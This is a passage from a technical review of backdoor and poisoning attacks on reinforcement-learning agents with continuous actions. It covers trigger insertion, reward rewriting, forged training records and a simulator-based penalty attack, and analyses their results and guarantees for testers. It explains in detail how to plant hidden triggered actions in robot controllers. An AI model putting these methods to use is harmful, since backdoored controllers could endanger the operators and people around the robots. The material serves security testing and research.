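These results are substantial because the target sets are small. The slider's target set has length 0.125 in an action range of length 2, or about 6% of the range. The vehicle's is a disc of radius 0.31 in a square with sides of length 2, or about 8% of the area. In five dimensions, the share is about 0.5%. These figures apply to targets well inside the action range.

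An agent trained without the attack could agree with the target policy far more often than chance, because both drive the vehicle towards the centre when it is far away and differ only when it gets close. Luo and colleagues don't report how often such an agent's actions fall in the target set, so it isn't clear how much of the attacked agent's agreement comes from the attack.

DDPG's results show how much the attack depends on the learner. Luo and colleagues suggest that TD3 copes better with an environment that changes over time, as it does under the LCBT attack. This can't explain DDPG's poor results under the oracle attack, which always replaces a deviation in the same way in a given state and step. On the two-dimensional vehicle, DDPG's agreement under the oracle attack fell from 83.6% to 77.5% with further training. More likely, DDPG had trouble learning the falsified task, perhaps because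 value drops abruptly at the edge of the target set. Some of the difference could also be chance, since Luo and colleagues give one percentage for each setting and no spread across training runs.

An agent that learns well is therefore easier to attack this way. If the attack fails on an agent that also learns its intended task poorly, the failure is little evidence of robustness. A tester should repeat the attack with the strongest learning algorithm the operator might use.

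### From these tasks to real robots

All three tasks are much simpler than controlling a robot. The action directly determines the change in position, without momentum, joints or sensor noise, and a bad action usually affects the reward immediately. A walking robot may fall several time steps after the action that caused the fall, which makes it harder for both the agent and the adversary to learn which actions are bad.

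LCBT's guarantee also assumes that similar actions have similar values. This doesn't hold for the slider at the end of its rail, where a slightly larger action causes a fall instead of a normal reward. The attack worked anyway, but a legged robot or a gripper has many such thresholds, and regions that mix safe and disastrous actions could mislead the search.

The black-box adversary needs full access to the training loop and a target policy for every state. Luo and colleagues got this policy by training an agent in a restricted version of the same environment, so their adversary needed at least a working copy of the task. A fixed target action wouldn't require a copy, but it would still have to satisfy the gap condition.

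A compromised simulator or training program could provide such access. The attack would be harder to hide when training on a physical robot, because the adversary would be making the robot execute bad actions, possibly tens of thousands of times. The agent may unlearn the target policy if it keeps training after the adversary leaves. DDPG would unlearn it more slowly than PPO, because it continues to learn from stored steps that include the falsified results.

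Before running an attack, a tester can estimate the gap in a simulator by trying many actions in a sample of states and following πᵒ afterwards. The sample can miss the states with the smallest gaps, so the estimate of Δ_min tends to be too high. If no sampled action does worse than πᵒ in some state, the adversary probably can't teach the target policy there without replacing target actions or falsifying rewards.

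The oracle attack is the best starting point because it separates whether the agent can learn the target from whether the adversary can find bad actions. The next step is to try replacing deviations with random actions. This requires no tree or knowledge of the environment, and it can work wherever πᵒ earns more than an average random action would.

Luo and colleagues don't report a comparison of LCBT with random replacement, and their five-dimensional experiment shows why one matters. The run had about 100,000 episodes and 59,049 state cells, so with evenly spread visits, the adversary would have seen each cell fewer than twice at each step of the episode. TD3 still learned the target policy on 97% of steps. Either the visits were concentrated in a small share of the cells, or almost any replacement action would have been bad enough. If random replacement works as well as LCBT, the exponent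 E doesn't indicate how hard the attack is on a machine with many joints.

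## Planting a triggered action during training

If an attack teaches an agent a new policy for every state, a routine test of the trained controller is likely to reveal it. An action-level backdoor changes only the agent's response to a trigger. Suppose the two-wheeled robot's trigger is a white cross in its camera image and the target action is (1, 1). The robot docks normally until the cross appears, then drives forward at full speed while the cross stays in view.

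To plant this backdoor, the adversary must show the agent the cross during training and make (1, 1) the agent's best response to it. The published attacks differ mainly in how they make (1, 1) the best response.

### Paying the agent for the target action

TrojDRL, which Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues introduced in 2019, plants a triggered action by changing the reward. On a small share of training steps, the adversary adds the trigger to the observation, for example as a block of colour in the image. The adversary then replaces the reward with 1 if the agent takes the target action and with −1 if it doesn't. The learning algorithm treats the altered rewards like any others, so the agent learns to take the target action when the trigger appears. A stronger version also replaces some of the agent's chosen actions with the target action.

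The backdoor reward has to exceed the later rewards the agent loses by taking the target action. Matching the target action earns 2 more than missing it, so if driving at full speed reduces the robot's later rewards by 3, it does better by ignoring the cross. The adversary can raise the backdoor reward, but Ma and colleagues found that performance on the proper task falls as it rises. They tried a range of fixed rewards on 38 backdoors in six tasks, and no single value worked for all of them. SleeperNets, which three of Daze's four authors introduced in 2024, instead calculates the backdoor reward from the agent's later rewards, so that the target action is the best choice.

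The agent also has to earn the reward for the target action, but with continuous actions it may never hit the target by chance, in which case every triggered step earns −1. Once the agent has learned to expect −1 whenever it sees the trigger, another −1 is no worse than expected, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one miss to another.

Rathbun and colleagues tested TrojDRL and SleeperNets on four Atari games with discrete actions, where TrojDRL succeeded 88% to 99% of the time and SleeperNets succeeded every time. On three simulated robots with continuous actions, an adapted TrojDRL succeeded 20% to 66% of the time and an adapted SleeperNets 0% to 8%.

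Rarely tried targets can't fully explain this drop. In the adapted versions, the altered reward depended on the distance from the target, so the agent could learn from near misses. The adapted TrojDRL was also the stronger version, which overrides some actions. The maximum-coordinate distance may also be a problem, because it depends only on the worst component. If one joint is off by 1.8 and the other five by less, correcting any of the five leaves the reward unchanged. However, Rathbun and colleagues' own attack, Daze, uses the same distance and succeeds. They suggest that reward-based attacks may need a new design for continuous actions, not just a new formula for the reward. They left out a third attack, Q-Incept, because it searches for the action with the highest estimated value, which is hard over a continuous range.

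### Writing the target into stored experience

Ma and colleagues deal with the rarely tried target by forging the evidence. Their attack, UNIDOOR, edits one step of the agent's stored experience at regular intervals:

1. It inserts the trigger by setting one number in the recorded state to a fixed value, such as 5.
2. On some of the edited steps, it replaces the recorded action with the target action plus uniform noise of up to 0.025 in each component.
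3. It sets the reward to r if the recorded action is within 0.05 of the target, and to −r otherwise.

The other edited steps keep the agent's own action, because if every edited record were a hit, the agent would have no examples of misses and could not learn where the target set ends. The noise gives the agent a small cluster of good actions instead of a single point. It rarely turns a forged hit into a miss, since with six components, fewer than 1% of the copies fall outside the tolerance. A larger noise radius tended to make the attack worse.

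Editing the records afterwards also pairs the target action with the next state that the agent's real action produced. If the robot turned gently but the forged record shows it driving at full speed, the record doesn't include the collision that full speed would have caused. An adversary can also run UNIDOOR live, between the agent and its environment, so that the agent experiences the consequences of the target action.

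The second part of UNIDOOR adjusts the reward r. It tracks running averages of the agent's performance on its proper task and of the attack's success rate, and compares both with a schedule of expected progress. It does not interfere with training at first, because the backdoor is simpler than the proper task and could otherwise dominate early training. It then raises r in steps while the proper task is on schedule and the backdoor is behind schedule.

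Once the success rate has levelled off, UNIDOOR halves the range of possible rewards. Suppose r is 4 and the range runs from 0.5 to 7.5. If the agent's performance on its normal task falls behind and is getting worse, 4 becomes the new upper limit and r drops to 2.25, the midpoint of the remaining range. If the attack's success then falls behind, 2.25 becomes the lower limit and r rises to 3.125.

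Ma and colleagues compared UNIDOOR with the reward rules of four earlier methods. The table shows two of these rules on the nine continuous combinations of task and algorithm, with one trigger per agent. The first is TrojDRL's. The second, from a method for watermarking policies, adds 10 to the reward for a match. Each cell gives the success rate and the benign performance, where 1 is the upper bound. MADDPG is a multi-agent version of DDPG.

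| Task and algorithm | 1 or −1 | Add 10 | UNIDOOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, PPO | 64.7%, 1.00 | 82.4%, 1.00 | 82.1%, 1.00 |
| Bipedal Walker, PPO | 88.3%, 0.97 | 99.8%, 0.51 | 89.1%, 0.88 |
| Hopper, PPO | 99.5%, 0.44 | 99.4%, 0.22 | 84.6%, 0.82 |
| Reacher, PPO | 99.5%, 0.95 | 99.6%, 0.61 | 98.5%, 0.99 |
| Half Cheetah, PPO | 95.2%, 0.66 | 94.9%, 0.31 | 97.0%, 0.84 |
| Predator-prey, DDPG | 2.8%, 1.00 | 20.5%, 1.00 | 78.2%, 0.94 |
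| WorldCom, DDPG | 2.9%, 0.97 | 23.6%, 0.99 | 97.6%, 0.93 |
| Predator-prey, MADDPG | 3.8%, 1.00 | 25.9%, 0.82 | 62.3%, 0.86 |
| WorldCom, MADDPG | 16.8%, 1.00 | 41.3%, 1.00 | 65.4%, 1.00 |
| Average | 52.6%, 0.89 | 65.3%, 0.72 | 83.9%, 0.92 |

The other two rules did much worse. One, which flips the sign of a negative reward when the action matches, averaged 14%. The other, which sets the reward for a match to the smallest positive reward in the task, averaged 11%.

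On the multi-agent tasks, UNIDOOR taught the backdoor more successfully than the fixed rewards, which mostly failed. On Hopper and Half Cheetah, the fixed rewards taught the backdoor very well but badly damaged the agent's normal behaviour, which UNIDOOR preserved. On Bipedal Walker, the simple rule of 1 or −1 gave a better combination of backdoor success and normal performance than UNIDOOR did.

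Ma and colleagues also removed parts of UNIDOOR one at a time. The success rates below are averages over tests with one trigger and tests with several. Without the forged target actions, the success rate fell from 88.8% to 42.1% on Hopper, Reacher and Half Cheetah, and from 53.3% to 9.5% on the multi-agent tasks. On a third group of mostly discrete tasks, it fell only from 85.5% to 84.3%. This is what one would expect if the forged actions help when the agent rarely takes the target action by chance.

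Removing the reward adjustment did even more damage, cutting success on the three robots to 1.1%. A fixed reward can work on these robots, since the rule of 1 or −1 succeeded at least 95% of the time. UNIDOOR's starting reward, which it derives from the task's ordinary rewards, was probably too small and stayed that way without the adjustment.

Ma and colleagues took only the reward rules from the earlier methods, so the rest of the attack, including the forged actions, may have come from UNIDOOR. That could explain why TrojDRL's rule did so much better in their tests than in those of Rathbun and colleagues. If so, TrojDRL by itself would do worse than the first column of the table suggests.

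Planting two triggers in one agent is harder than planting one. When each trigger had its own target action, UNIDOOR's success rate with DDPG fell from 97.6% to 4.9% on WorldCom, and from 84.6% to 65.6% on Hopper. On Half Cheetah it fell only from 97.0% to 95.4%, although its two target actions were opposite extremes.

UNIDOOR gave uneven results when it started from a fully trained agent. On Pendulum, it succeeded 86.6% of the time, slightly more than when it attacked from the start of training. On Bipedal Walker, it succeeded only 33.3% of the time. The combined score there also averaged 0.333, with benign performance at 1.00, as expected if the backdoor worked perfectly in a third of the runs and not at all in the others. Ma and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes harder to change as training progresses.

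An adversary who keeps triggering a planted action can severely lower an agent's score. Pendulum agents normally averaged −160, but they scored −1,370 under one trigger and −1,235 under another, about as badly as a random policy.

### Editing a finished model

Dai and colleagues attack models that learn to reproduce recorded actions, so the adversary can supply the target action as the right answer.

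Changing the rewards should therefore make little difference, because the model uses them only as an input. Dai and colleagues tested this by varying the rewards on the triggered steps while planting a backdoor. Attack success and benign performance followed much the same course whatever the reward. Their target was the boundary action with every component at 1, so the test doesn't rule out an effect on harder targets.

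Their attack, TrojanTO, needs write access to the trained model and ten recorded episodes, about 0.3% of an average dataset in their tests. It has three parts:

- **Choosing the episodes.** The adversary keeps only episodes above a minimum length, on the assumption that longer ones show more successful behaviour. Training on failed episodes would damage the model's normal performance.
- **Changing one step.** The adversary copies each batch of data and adds the trigger to a single recent state in the copy. One part of the training loss penalises the distance between the model's response to that state and the target action. The other part penalises errors on the unaltered batch, which keeps the normal behaviour in place.
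- **Fitting the trigger to the model.** The trigger is a set of numbers added to three components of the state. The adversary alternates between adjusting these numbers to bring the output closer to the target and adjusting the model's parameters. Halfway through, it fixes the trigger and continues with the parameters alone.

TrojanTO succeeded 71.9% of the time and kept 91.4% of the clean model's performance, on average across three model types, six tasks and three target actions. Baffle, which poisons the dataset before training, succeeded 36.9% of the time, although it altered 10% of the episodes. IMC, which also optimises the trigger and the model together, succeeded 57.5% of the time.

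When Dai and colleagues optimised the trigger before the model instead of alternating between the two, the attack's success rate fell to 50.7%. When they added the trigger to every state in the copied batch instead of one, it fell to 52.8%. They suggest that a model trained on a long run of triggered states doesn't recognise a trigger that appears only once in operation. Leaving out episode selection reduced the success rate only to 67.8%, but lowered benign performance from 91.4% to 85.0%.

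The attack's success depended heavily on which state components contained the trigger. When the target action was 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a trigger in the first three components tested succeeded 91.5% of the time on HalfCheetah and 88.0% on Walker2d. Moving it to another set of three cut success to 0% and 1.3%, respectively. Dai and colleagues tried to predict good positions from the model's gradients but found no useful relationship. A failed test with one trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn the target action.

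More data didn't solve the problem of precise targets. On Hopper, ten episodes gave success rates of 48% and 47% for two interior targets, and 500 episodes gave 50% and 54%.

Dai and colleagues also planted a version in which one appearance of the trigger produces the target action for several steps. With the all-1 target, it worked for up to 15 steps, and combined scores were 0.88 to 0.97 on three tasks. The effect can persist because the triggered state remains in the model's input. It ends when that state drops out of the input after about 20 steps.

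### Using another agent's behaviour as the trigger

The attacks described so far require access to the victim's data or network. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an adversary sometimes needs neither. Developers often train an agent against ready-made opponents. In the paper's attack, SCAB, the adversary supplies one of these opponents, and the trigger is a sequence of that opponent's legal moves.

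Most of the time, the opponent plays to win, but occasionally it performs the trigger moves. If the victim responds with the target actions, the opponent loses on purpose until it has given away a set amount of reward. Otherwise, it goes back to playing normally. The victim's rewards are genuine, but it earns more of them after the target actions.

Liu and colleagues mainly tested SCAB on Atari games with discrete actions. With a 3% trigger probability, its success rate ranged from 31% to 91%, depending on the game, learning algorithm and network. They also tested it on one two-player game with continuous actions, each with five components between 0 and 1. The trigger and the target were both four consecutive all-zero actions, and the victim's actions had to be within 0.01 of zero in every component. SCAB succeeded 78.0% of the time with a trigger probability of 3% and 83.4% with 5%.

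This is a strict tolerance, but the target was on the boundary, since no component can go below zero. The adversary can reward only actions the victim already takes. A victim acting uniformly at random would produce four such actions in a row about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, so this victim must have output values near zero far more often than that. Liu and colleagues don't report how often it did so without the trigger, and they don't test an interior target.

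The attack also damaged the victim's normal play. Against an opponent that never used the trigger, the average return fell from −24.4 to −42.7 at the 3% setting and to −47.8 at 5%. The drop looked smaller during training, when the average returns were −32.6 and −37.8, perhaps because the malicious opponent was giving away some rewards. A tester who evaluates the agent only against the opponent it trained with could therefore overestimate its ability.

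### Punishing everything except the target

Rathbun and colleagues designed Daze for an adversary who controls the simulator. Many simulators receive an action and return the next state, while the developer's code calculates the reward. An adversary who controls such a simulator cannot read or change the rewards, but can choose which action the simulated machine carries out.

Daze uses random actions as a penalty. It needs no knowledge of the task, because a trained policy does better than random in nearly every task. The table shows the agent's decision process. In a "dazed" state, the observation carries a distinctive mark and the agent has no control. β is the share of steps on which the trigger appears, and p is the probability that the daze continues.

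| The agent sees | Its action | The simulator carries out | What the agent sees next |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary state | Any | The agent's action | A triggered state with probability β, otherwise an ordinary one |
| A triggered state | Inside the target set | The action the agent would take without the trigger | An ordinary state |
| A triggered state | Outside the target set | A random action | A dazed state |
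| A dazed state | Any | A random action | A dazed state with probability p, otherwise an ordinary one |

Daze can teach very harmful actions because the simulator never carries out the target action in a triggered state (second row). It shows the agent the same state without the trigger and lets it choose again. The robot therefore incurs no penalty in training for outputting (1, 1) when the cross appears, even at the top of a staircase, but in operation the command goes to its motors.

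Unlike the action-replacement attacks that leave target actions alone, Daze also replaces the target action, so it can teach an agent to take even the worst available action. It has to intervene only on triggered steps and during the dazes that follow a failure to take the target action.

In the process above, every miss has the same expected penalty, which is six random steps (including the first) when p = 0.8. Rathbun and colleagues ran a version in which the penalty depends on the size of the miss. If the largest component error is D, the simulator carries out k × D random actions, rounded up, but there is no penalty for errors below a small cutoff.

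Suppose the target action is (1, 1), k is 8, and each random step lowers the robot's total reward by 0.3. If the robot responds to the cross with (0, 0), D is 1 and it loses control for eight steps, which lowers its total reward by 2.4. With (0.5, 0.5), it loses control for four steps and the reduction is 1.2. With (0.9, 0.9), it loses control for one step and the reduction is 0.3. The robot's total reward rises as its action gets closer to the target, although nobody has altered a reward.

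The penalty works only if random actions do harm. A wheeled robot in open space may lose little from a few random actions, but a legged robot may fall. Rathbun and colleagues assume in their proofs that random actions are never part of the best policy. They argue that in practice it is enough for a dazed agent to have some chance of reaching a state where random actions are worse than good ones.

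### Results in simulation

Rathbun and colleagues trained agents for two million steps on each of three standard robot tasks and showed the trigger on 1% of steps, or about 20,000 times. They set k to 8, used a tolerance of 0.2 in every component, and averaged the results over five training runs. The first three columns of results are for PPO agents.

| Task and number of action components | Daze | Adapted TrojDRL | Adapted SleeperNets | Daze with TD3 |
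|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, 6 | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 99.5% |
| Hopper, 3 | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 99.9% |
| Reacher, 2 | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | 100% |

Agents trained with PPO and attacked by Daze had benign returns close to those of clean agents: 1,628 versus 1,736 on Half Cheetah, 2,322 versus 2,085 on Hopper, and −5.1 versus −5.4 on Reacher. TrojDRL cut benign returns to 604 on Half Cheetah and 985 on Hopper.

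Daze's high success rates are unlikely to be the result of competent agents taking the target action anyway. Agents attacked with SleeperNets also kept most of their normal performance, yet they rarely or never took that action when they saw the trigger.

Daze also altered more of the training than the other attacks did. On Half Cheetah, agents spent 2.0% of steps in a dazed state, or two steps for every appearance of the trigger. They spent 0.3% of steps dazed on Hopper and 0.19% on Reacher, so most triggers there led to no penalty. An agent that acted uniformly at random on Half Cheetah would miss the target action by about 1.7 on average and lose control for about 14 steps each time. The low averages suggest that the agents learned the target early. Rathbun and colleagues report that showing the trigger more often didn't help the other attacks and often lowered the agents' returns.

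Three features of these tests limit what they show:

- The target was −1 in every component, so the tests don't show that Daze can teach an intermediate action.
- The trigger was an artificial flag, an extra number at the end of the state, and so was the mark for a dazed state. The agent didn't have to pick either out of a noisy image. The tests show that it can learn the link between trigger and action, but not that it would recognise a physical trigger.
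- Rathbun and colleagues adapted the two rival attacks themselves. They chose settings that maximised each attack's performance, but a better adaptation might narrow the gap.

They partly addressed the second point with two simulated tasks that use depth-camera images and a plus-shaped object as the trigger. Daze succeeded 92.3% of the time at the intersection and 93.2% with the ball-carrying robot. They later ran both agents on real robots. Adapted TrojDRL succeeded 65.5% and 5.4% of the time, respectively. SleeperNets did far better here than on the standard tasks. It beat Daze at the intersection, but with reduced benign return, and averaged 74.5% with the ball-carrying robot. Its standard deviation there was 49 percentage points, so it probably worked almost perfectly in some training runs and failed in others.

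Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Daze works better with TD3 because TD3 estimates an action's value partly from its own estimate of the next state's value. Once it has learned that dazed states are bad, it can immediately lower its estimate for any action that leads to one. PPO relies more on the rewards that follow, which vary more from one episode to the next. TD3's policy is also deterministic, so random variation doesn't move its actions away from the target. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

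TD3's benign performance is less certain on Hopper. The attacked agents averaged 3,292, but the return and standard deviation listed for clean TD3 agents are identical to those for PPO, which looks like a copying error. On Half Cheetah and Reacher, attacked and clean TD3 agents performed about equally well.

### How the length of the penalty matters

On Hopper, Rathbun and colleagues varied k and the share of steps with the trigger. The largest possible error is 2, so the longest penalty is 2k steps. The table gives the success rates.

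| k | Longest penalty | Trigger on 0.25% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 steps | 29.7% | 26.5% | 40.3% | 25.2% |
| 4 | 8 steps | 79.7% | 89.3% | 69.9% | 55.0% |
| 8 | 16 steps | 86.9% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| 16 | 32 steps | 95.2% | 98.1% | 95.6% | 85.8% |

The entry for k = 8 and 1% is slightly below the 94.1% in the main results, although the settings appear to be the same. The difference is small compared with the variation between training runs.

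Longer penalties helped at every trigger rate, except that k = 16 did no better than k = 8 when the trigger appeared on 2% of steps. Showing the trigger more often didn't consistently help, and a rate of 2% was never better than 0.5%. Combining k = 16 with the 2% rate also lowered the average benign return to 1,408, with a standard deviation of 854, so some agents probably failed to learn their proper task.

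Raising k increases the penalty for each miss and makes the penalty vary more finely with the size of the miss. With k = 1, misses of 0.3 and 0.9 both lead to one random step, so the agent gains nothing by reducing a miss from 0.9 to 0.3. With k = 8, they lead to three and eight random steps. The experiment doesn't show which effect matters more.

The second effect would matter most for an interior target. With k = 8, any miss between the cutoff and 0.125 leads to a single random step, so the agent gets little feedback to help it get closer within that range. For a boundary target, the agent can keep pushing its outputs in the same direction. To test whether Daze can force a precise command, a tester should therefore repeat the attack with interior targets and several values of k.

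## Reading approximate and exact guarantees

Rathbun and colleagues support Daze with two theorems as well as experiments. In one theorem, the agent's error is exactly zero, whereas they count errors of up to 0.2 as successes when they report success rates for continuous actions. An exact guarantee is a proof that the agent takes the target action itself, and an approximate guarantee is a proof that its action falls in the target set. The two are the same for discrete actions, but for continuous actions a tester has to work out which one a theorem provides.

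### Daze's two theorems

Both theorems are about the corrupted process, meaning the task as the agent experiences it while the simulator interferes. The adversarial error in a triggered state is the average distance between the agent's action and the target action. With discrete actions, it is the probability of taking any action other than the target.

Theorem 1 states that a policy that is optimal in the corrupted process has zero adversarial error in every triggered state. Theorem 2 states that such a policy is also optimal in the original task. Together they would give the adversary a backdoor that always works and does not reduce the agent's performance when the trigger is absent.

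Rathbun and colleagues call a policy "reasonable" if, in every state, following it earns more than taking one uniformly random action and then following it. For their theorems, they assume that for every unreasonable policy, some reasonable policy earns strictly more from every state. They describe this as requiring that random actions are never part of an optimal policy.

The formal version is much stronger than the description. Suppose the two-wheeled robot acts randomly on its first step, acts optimally afterwards, and never returns to its starting point. Its policy is unreasonable, but no other policy can earn more from the later states. Almost any task in which the agent leaves some state for good therefore violates the formal assumption. But the theorems need only the weaker version, that in every state a random action is worth less on average than the best action.

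### How the proof works

Rathbun and colleagues write out the proof for discrete actions. They compare the corrupted process with a harmless copy that has the same triggered and dazed states but leaves the agent in control throughout.

1. In the harmless copy, the marks change what the agent sees but not what it can achieve. The best policy there earns as much as the best policy in the original task.
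2. An agent in the harmless copy can reproduce anything that happens in the corrupted process by acting randomly whenever it sees the dazed mark. The corrupted process therefore can't offer more reward.
3. A policy that plays optimally in ordinary states and takes the target action in triggered states never loses control. It earns the same maximum in the corrupted process.
4. If an optimal policy sometimes missed the target, its counterpart in the harmless copy would be optimal while sometimes acting randomly. This contradicts the assumption.

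Theorem 2 follows because a policy that never misses is never dazed, so its behaviour in ordinary states has to solve the original task.

A shorter argument gives the size of the incentive. In a triggered version of state s, hitting the target is worth V*(s), the most the agent can earn from s in the original task. After a miss, the simulator carries out at least one random action, and the agent can then do no better than play optimally. Each miss therefore costs at least

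g(s) = V*(s) − the average of Q*(s, a) over random actions a.

If V*(s) is 8 and a random action has an average value of 7.7, a miss lowers the value by at least 0.3. The weaker assumption is exactly that g(s) is positive in every state.

### From "equals the target" to "within the tolerance"

To extend the proof to continuous actions, Rathbun and colleagues replace sums with integrals and "the action equals the target" with "the error is at most τ". The argument still works, but it now proves only that an optimal policy's error is at most τ.

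They acknowledge this in a note at the end of the proof and suggest two ways to get back to zero. One is to set τ to zero. The other, which they use in practice, is to count any error below τ as zero.

If errors within the tolerance count as zero, "zero error" means only that the action is in the target set. Suppose the target action is (0.5, −0.5) and the tolerance τ is 0.2. A robot that outputs (0.69, −0.31) whenever it sees the trigger has zero error by this measure, although it misses by 0.19 on each wheel every time. The theoretical process does not push its output closer to the target, because the simulator treats all actions in the target set alike. The guarantee is valid but approximate, and a tester should read it as "error at most τ".

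### Setting the tolerance to zero

Theorem 1 gives an exact guarantee when τ = 0, provided that a policy can put all its probability on one action. The policy that always takes the target action when the trigger is present is then optimal. A policy with a probability density is never optimal, because it takes the exact target action with probability zero.

Such policies also perform equally badly in triggered states if they behave the same way elsewhere, because every miss in the theoretical process has the same expected penalty. A Gaussian centred on the target with a standard deviation of 0.001 loses control every time, and so does one centred on the opposite corner of the action range. Comparing the two therefore gives a learning algorithm no evidence that the first is better.

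The table shows which policies can output an exact target, ignoring the rounding of computer numbers.

| Policy as deployed | Probability of an exact interior target | Probability of an exact boundary target |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, unclipped | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian, clipped | 0 | between 0 and 1 |
| Gaussian, squashed with tanh | 0 | 0 |
| Deterministic, clipped | 0 or 1 in each state | 0 or 1 in each state |
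| Deterministic, ending in tanh | 0 or 1 in each state | 0 |

With clipping, a Gaussian policy can hit a boundary target exactly, with probability as close to 1 as the adversary likes. The probability never reaches 1 because a Gaussian can always produce a value short of the limit. Similarly, under an approximate guarantee for an interior target, a Gaussian policy always has some chance of leaving the target set, so it can approach the optimal policy in the theorem by reducing its noise but can't equal it.

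A deterministic policy can output an interior target action exactly, but it may never do so during training. With τ = 0, TD3's exploration noise makes every triggered action miss the target, even if the network's output is exactly right before the noise is added. The trained network would also have to output exactly the same action for every triggered observation.

Boundary targets are easier to hit here too, because clipping a noisy action can put it exactly on the boundary. Rathbun and colleagues don't show how many of their TD3 agents' hits on the boundary target were exact, or whether an interior target would have worked.

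### Shrinking the target set in action replacement

The oracle attack of Luo and colleagues, which replaces every action outside the target set with the worst one, has the same problem. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the target set in each state shrinks to a single action. Their lemma still holds, because the target policy remains optimal in the falsified task as long as its action is better than the worst one in every state.

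Their bound on the number of replacements also remains true, but it no longer limits anything. If the agent explores with a density, all its actions miss and the adversary replaces every one. Each replacement costs the agent at least Δ_min, the smallest gap between the target action and the worst action. Over K episodes of H steps, its regret is therefore at least

K × H × Δ_min.

The bound divides regret by Δ_min, which gives at least K × H, the total number of steps. Suppose the robot trains for 100,000 episodes of ten steps and the gap is 0.05. Its regret is at least 50,000, so the bound allows at least a million replacements in a run of a million steps.

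At zero tolerance, regret therefore can't grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so no useful guarantee is possible. Delaying the attack doesn't help, because being close to the target earns nothing once the attack starts.

A better learning algorithm wouldn't solve this. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the learner repeatedly chooses a number between 0 and 1 and observes a loss. The loss is 0.25 at 0.5 and rises with distance from there, except at one hidden number, where it drops to 0.1. The hidden number can't be inferred from the losses nearby, so no algorithm is guaranteed to find it in finitely many rounds. A learner that never finds it has regret of at least 0.15 per round, or 1,500 after 10,000 rounds.

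The example works only if the hidden number is somewhere the learner has no special reason to try. An algorithm that always tests 0 and 1 would find the number if it were at either point, and an agent whose actions are clipped similarly tends to try boundary actions.

An adversary can also expose the agent to the target action, as Ma and colleagues did with forged records. *Angel or Demon* (2026), a study of backdoors and of methods that keep networks able to learn, adds "action tampering" to every attack it tests because agents rarely take the target action on their own. It still uses a tolerance of 0.1 for Bipedal Walker and 0.05 for its other tasks. Tampering can show the agent where the target is, but a policy with a probability density still has zero probability of hitting an exact interior target.

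### What a smaller tolerance costs

Krishnamurthy and colleagues avoid the hidden-number problem by comparing the learner with the best random choice from a band of actions, rather than with the best single action. The band extends a distance h either side of its centre, so it can't concentrate on one hidden number, and the learner no longer has to find that number. For every h above zero, they obtain regret of order √(T/h) over T rounds, without assuming that similar actions have similar losses. The bound grows without limit as h approaches zero.

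Zhu and Mineiro (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret*, generalise this idea. In their version, h is a share of the action range, and 1/h acts as the effective number of actions. Their result converts directly into a bound on misses. Let every hit have a loss of 0 and every miss a loss of 1, and let h be the target set's share of the range. Spreading choices evenly over the target set gives a loss of 0, so the learner's regret is its expected number of misses. The bound becomes

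expected misses in T rounds ≤ √(4TG/h),

where G measures how hard the losses are to predict. For an interior target with d components, h is τ^d, the same as a uniformly random agent's chance of an accidental hit. If G is 10, the table shows how many rounds the bound requires to guarantee a miss rate of at most 10%.

| Action components | Tolerance | Effective number of actions | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
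| 2 | 0.2 | 25 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2,500 | 10 million |
| 6 | 0.2 | 15,625 | 62.5 million |
| 6 | 0.02 | 15.6 billion | 62.5 trillion |

These figures are for Zhu and Mineiro's own algorithm in a problem without a sequence of states, so they aren't estimates of how long PPO or TD3 would need. They also don't rely on any assumption about how losses vary within the range. Daze, with its graded penalty and a boundary target, needed only about 20,000 triggers for six components.

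### Why every positive tolerance is still not zero

An attack can be proven to work for any tolerance above zero and still never produce the exact target action, because the proof allows a different trained policy for each tolerance. An adversary could run the attack with tolerances of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and each agent could miss the target by exactly the tolerance it trained with, which would still meet the guarantee.

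If the same policy were always within every positive tolerance of the target, its distance from the target would be zero and the guarantee would be exact. A proof that a trained policy is within 0.01 of the target doesn't establish this, because the policy might not be within 0.001.

A noisy policy's hit rate falls as the tolerance shrinks. The table gives hit rates for the two-wheeled robot when its mean action exactly equals an interior target.

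| Tolerance | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.006% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Reducing the noise moves the drop to a smaller tolerance but doesn't remove it.

An algorithm that handles every tolerance h at once doesn't help either. Krishnamurthy and colleagues have one with regret of order √T/h. Ignoring constants, its average regret per round after a million rounds is at most 1/(1,000h). The largest possible loss is 1, so the bound is uninformative when h is below 0.001. A longer run lowers this threshold, but no finite run brings it to zero.

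### When exactness returns

When an agent chooses from a finite set of actions, a single action can have a positive probability. Zhu and Mineiro point out that their measure of regret equals ordinary regret when h is 1 divided by the number of actions. If the robot has 21 settings per wheel, each pair of speeds is one of 441 actions, and a learner can find any of them by trial and error. Theorem 1 then applies as Rathbun and colleagues proved it, with no tolerance.

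The same is true of models such as OpenVLA, which choose each action component from a fixed list of tokens.

An exact guarantee for the nearest setting on such a list can leave a larger error than an approximate guarantee. If the settings are 0.1 apart, the nearest one to a target of 0.53 is 0.5. That is off by 0.03, which is more than an approximate guarantee with a tolerance of 0.01 would allow.

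Rounding a continuous policy's output has a similar effect. For example, suppose a Gaussian policy is centred on the target (0.5, −0.5) with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the controller rounds each component of the command to the nearest 0.1, the robot outputs exactly the target on 15% of steps. If it rounds to the nearest 0.01, the rate is 0.16%. These are the original policy's hit rates at tolerances of 0.05 and 0.005, so an exact match after rounding still includes a tolerance of half the rounding step.

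A finite list also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the target. In Liu and colleagues' supply-chain attack, agents playing the video game Pong had to respond to a trigger with three exact moves. The attack succeeded 62.0% of the time when the target was to move up three times, but only 22.2% when the target was to stay still, move up and move down.

### Optimal policies and trained ones

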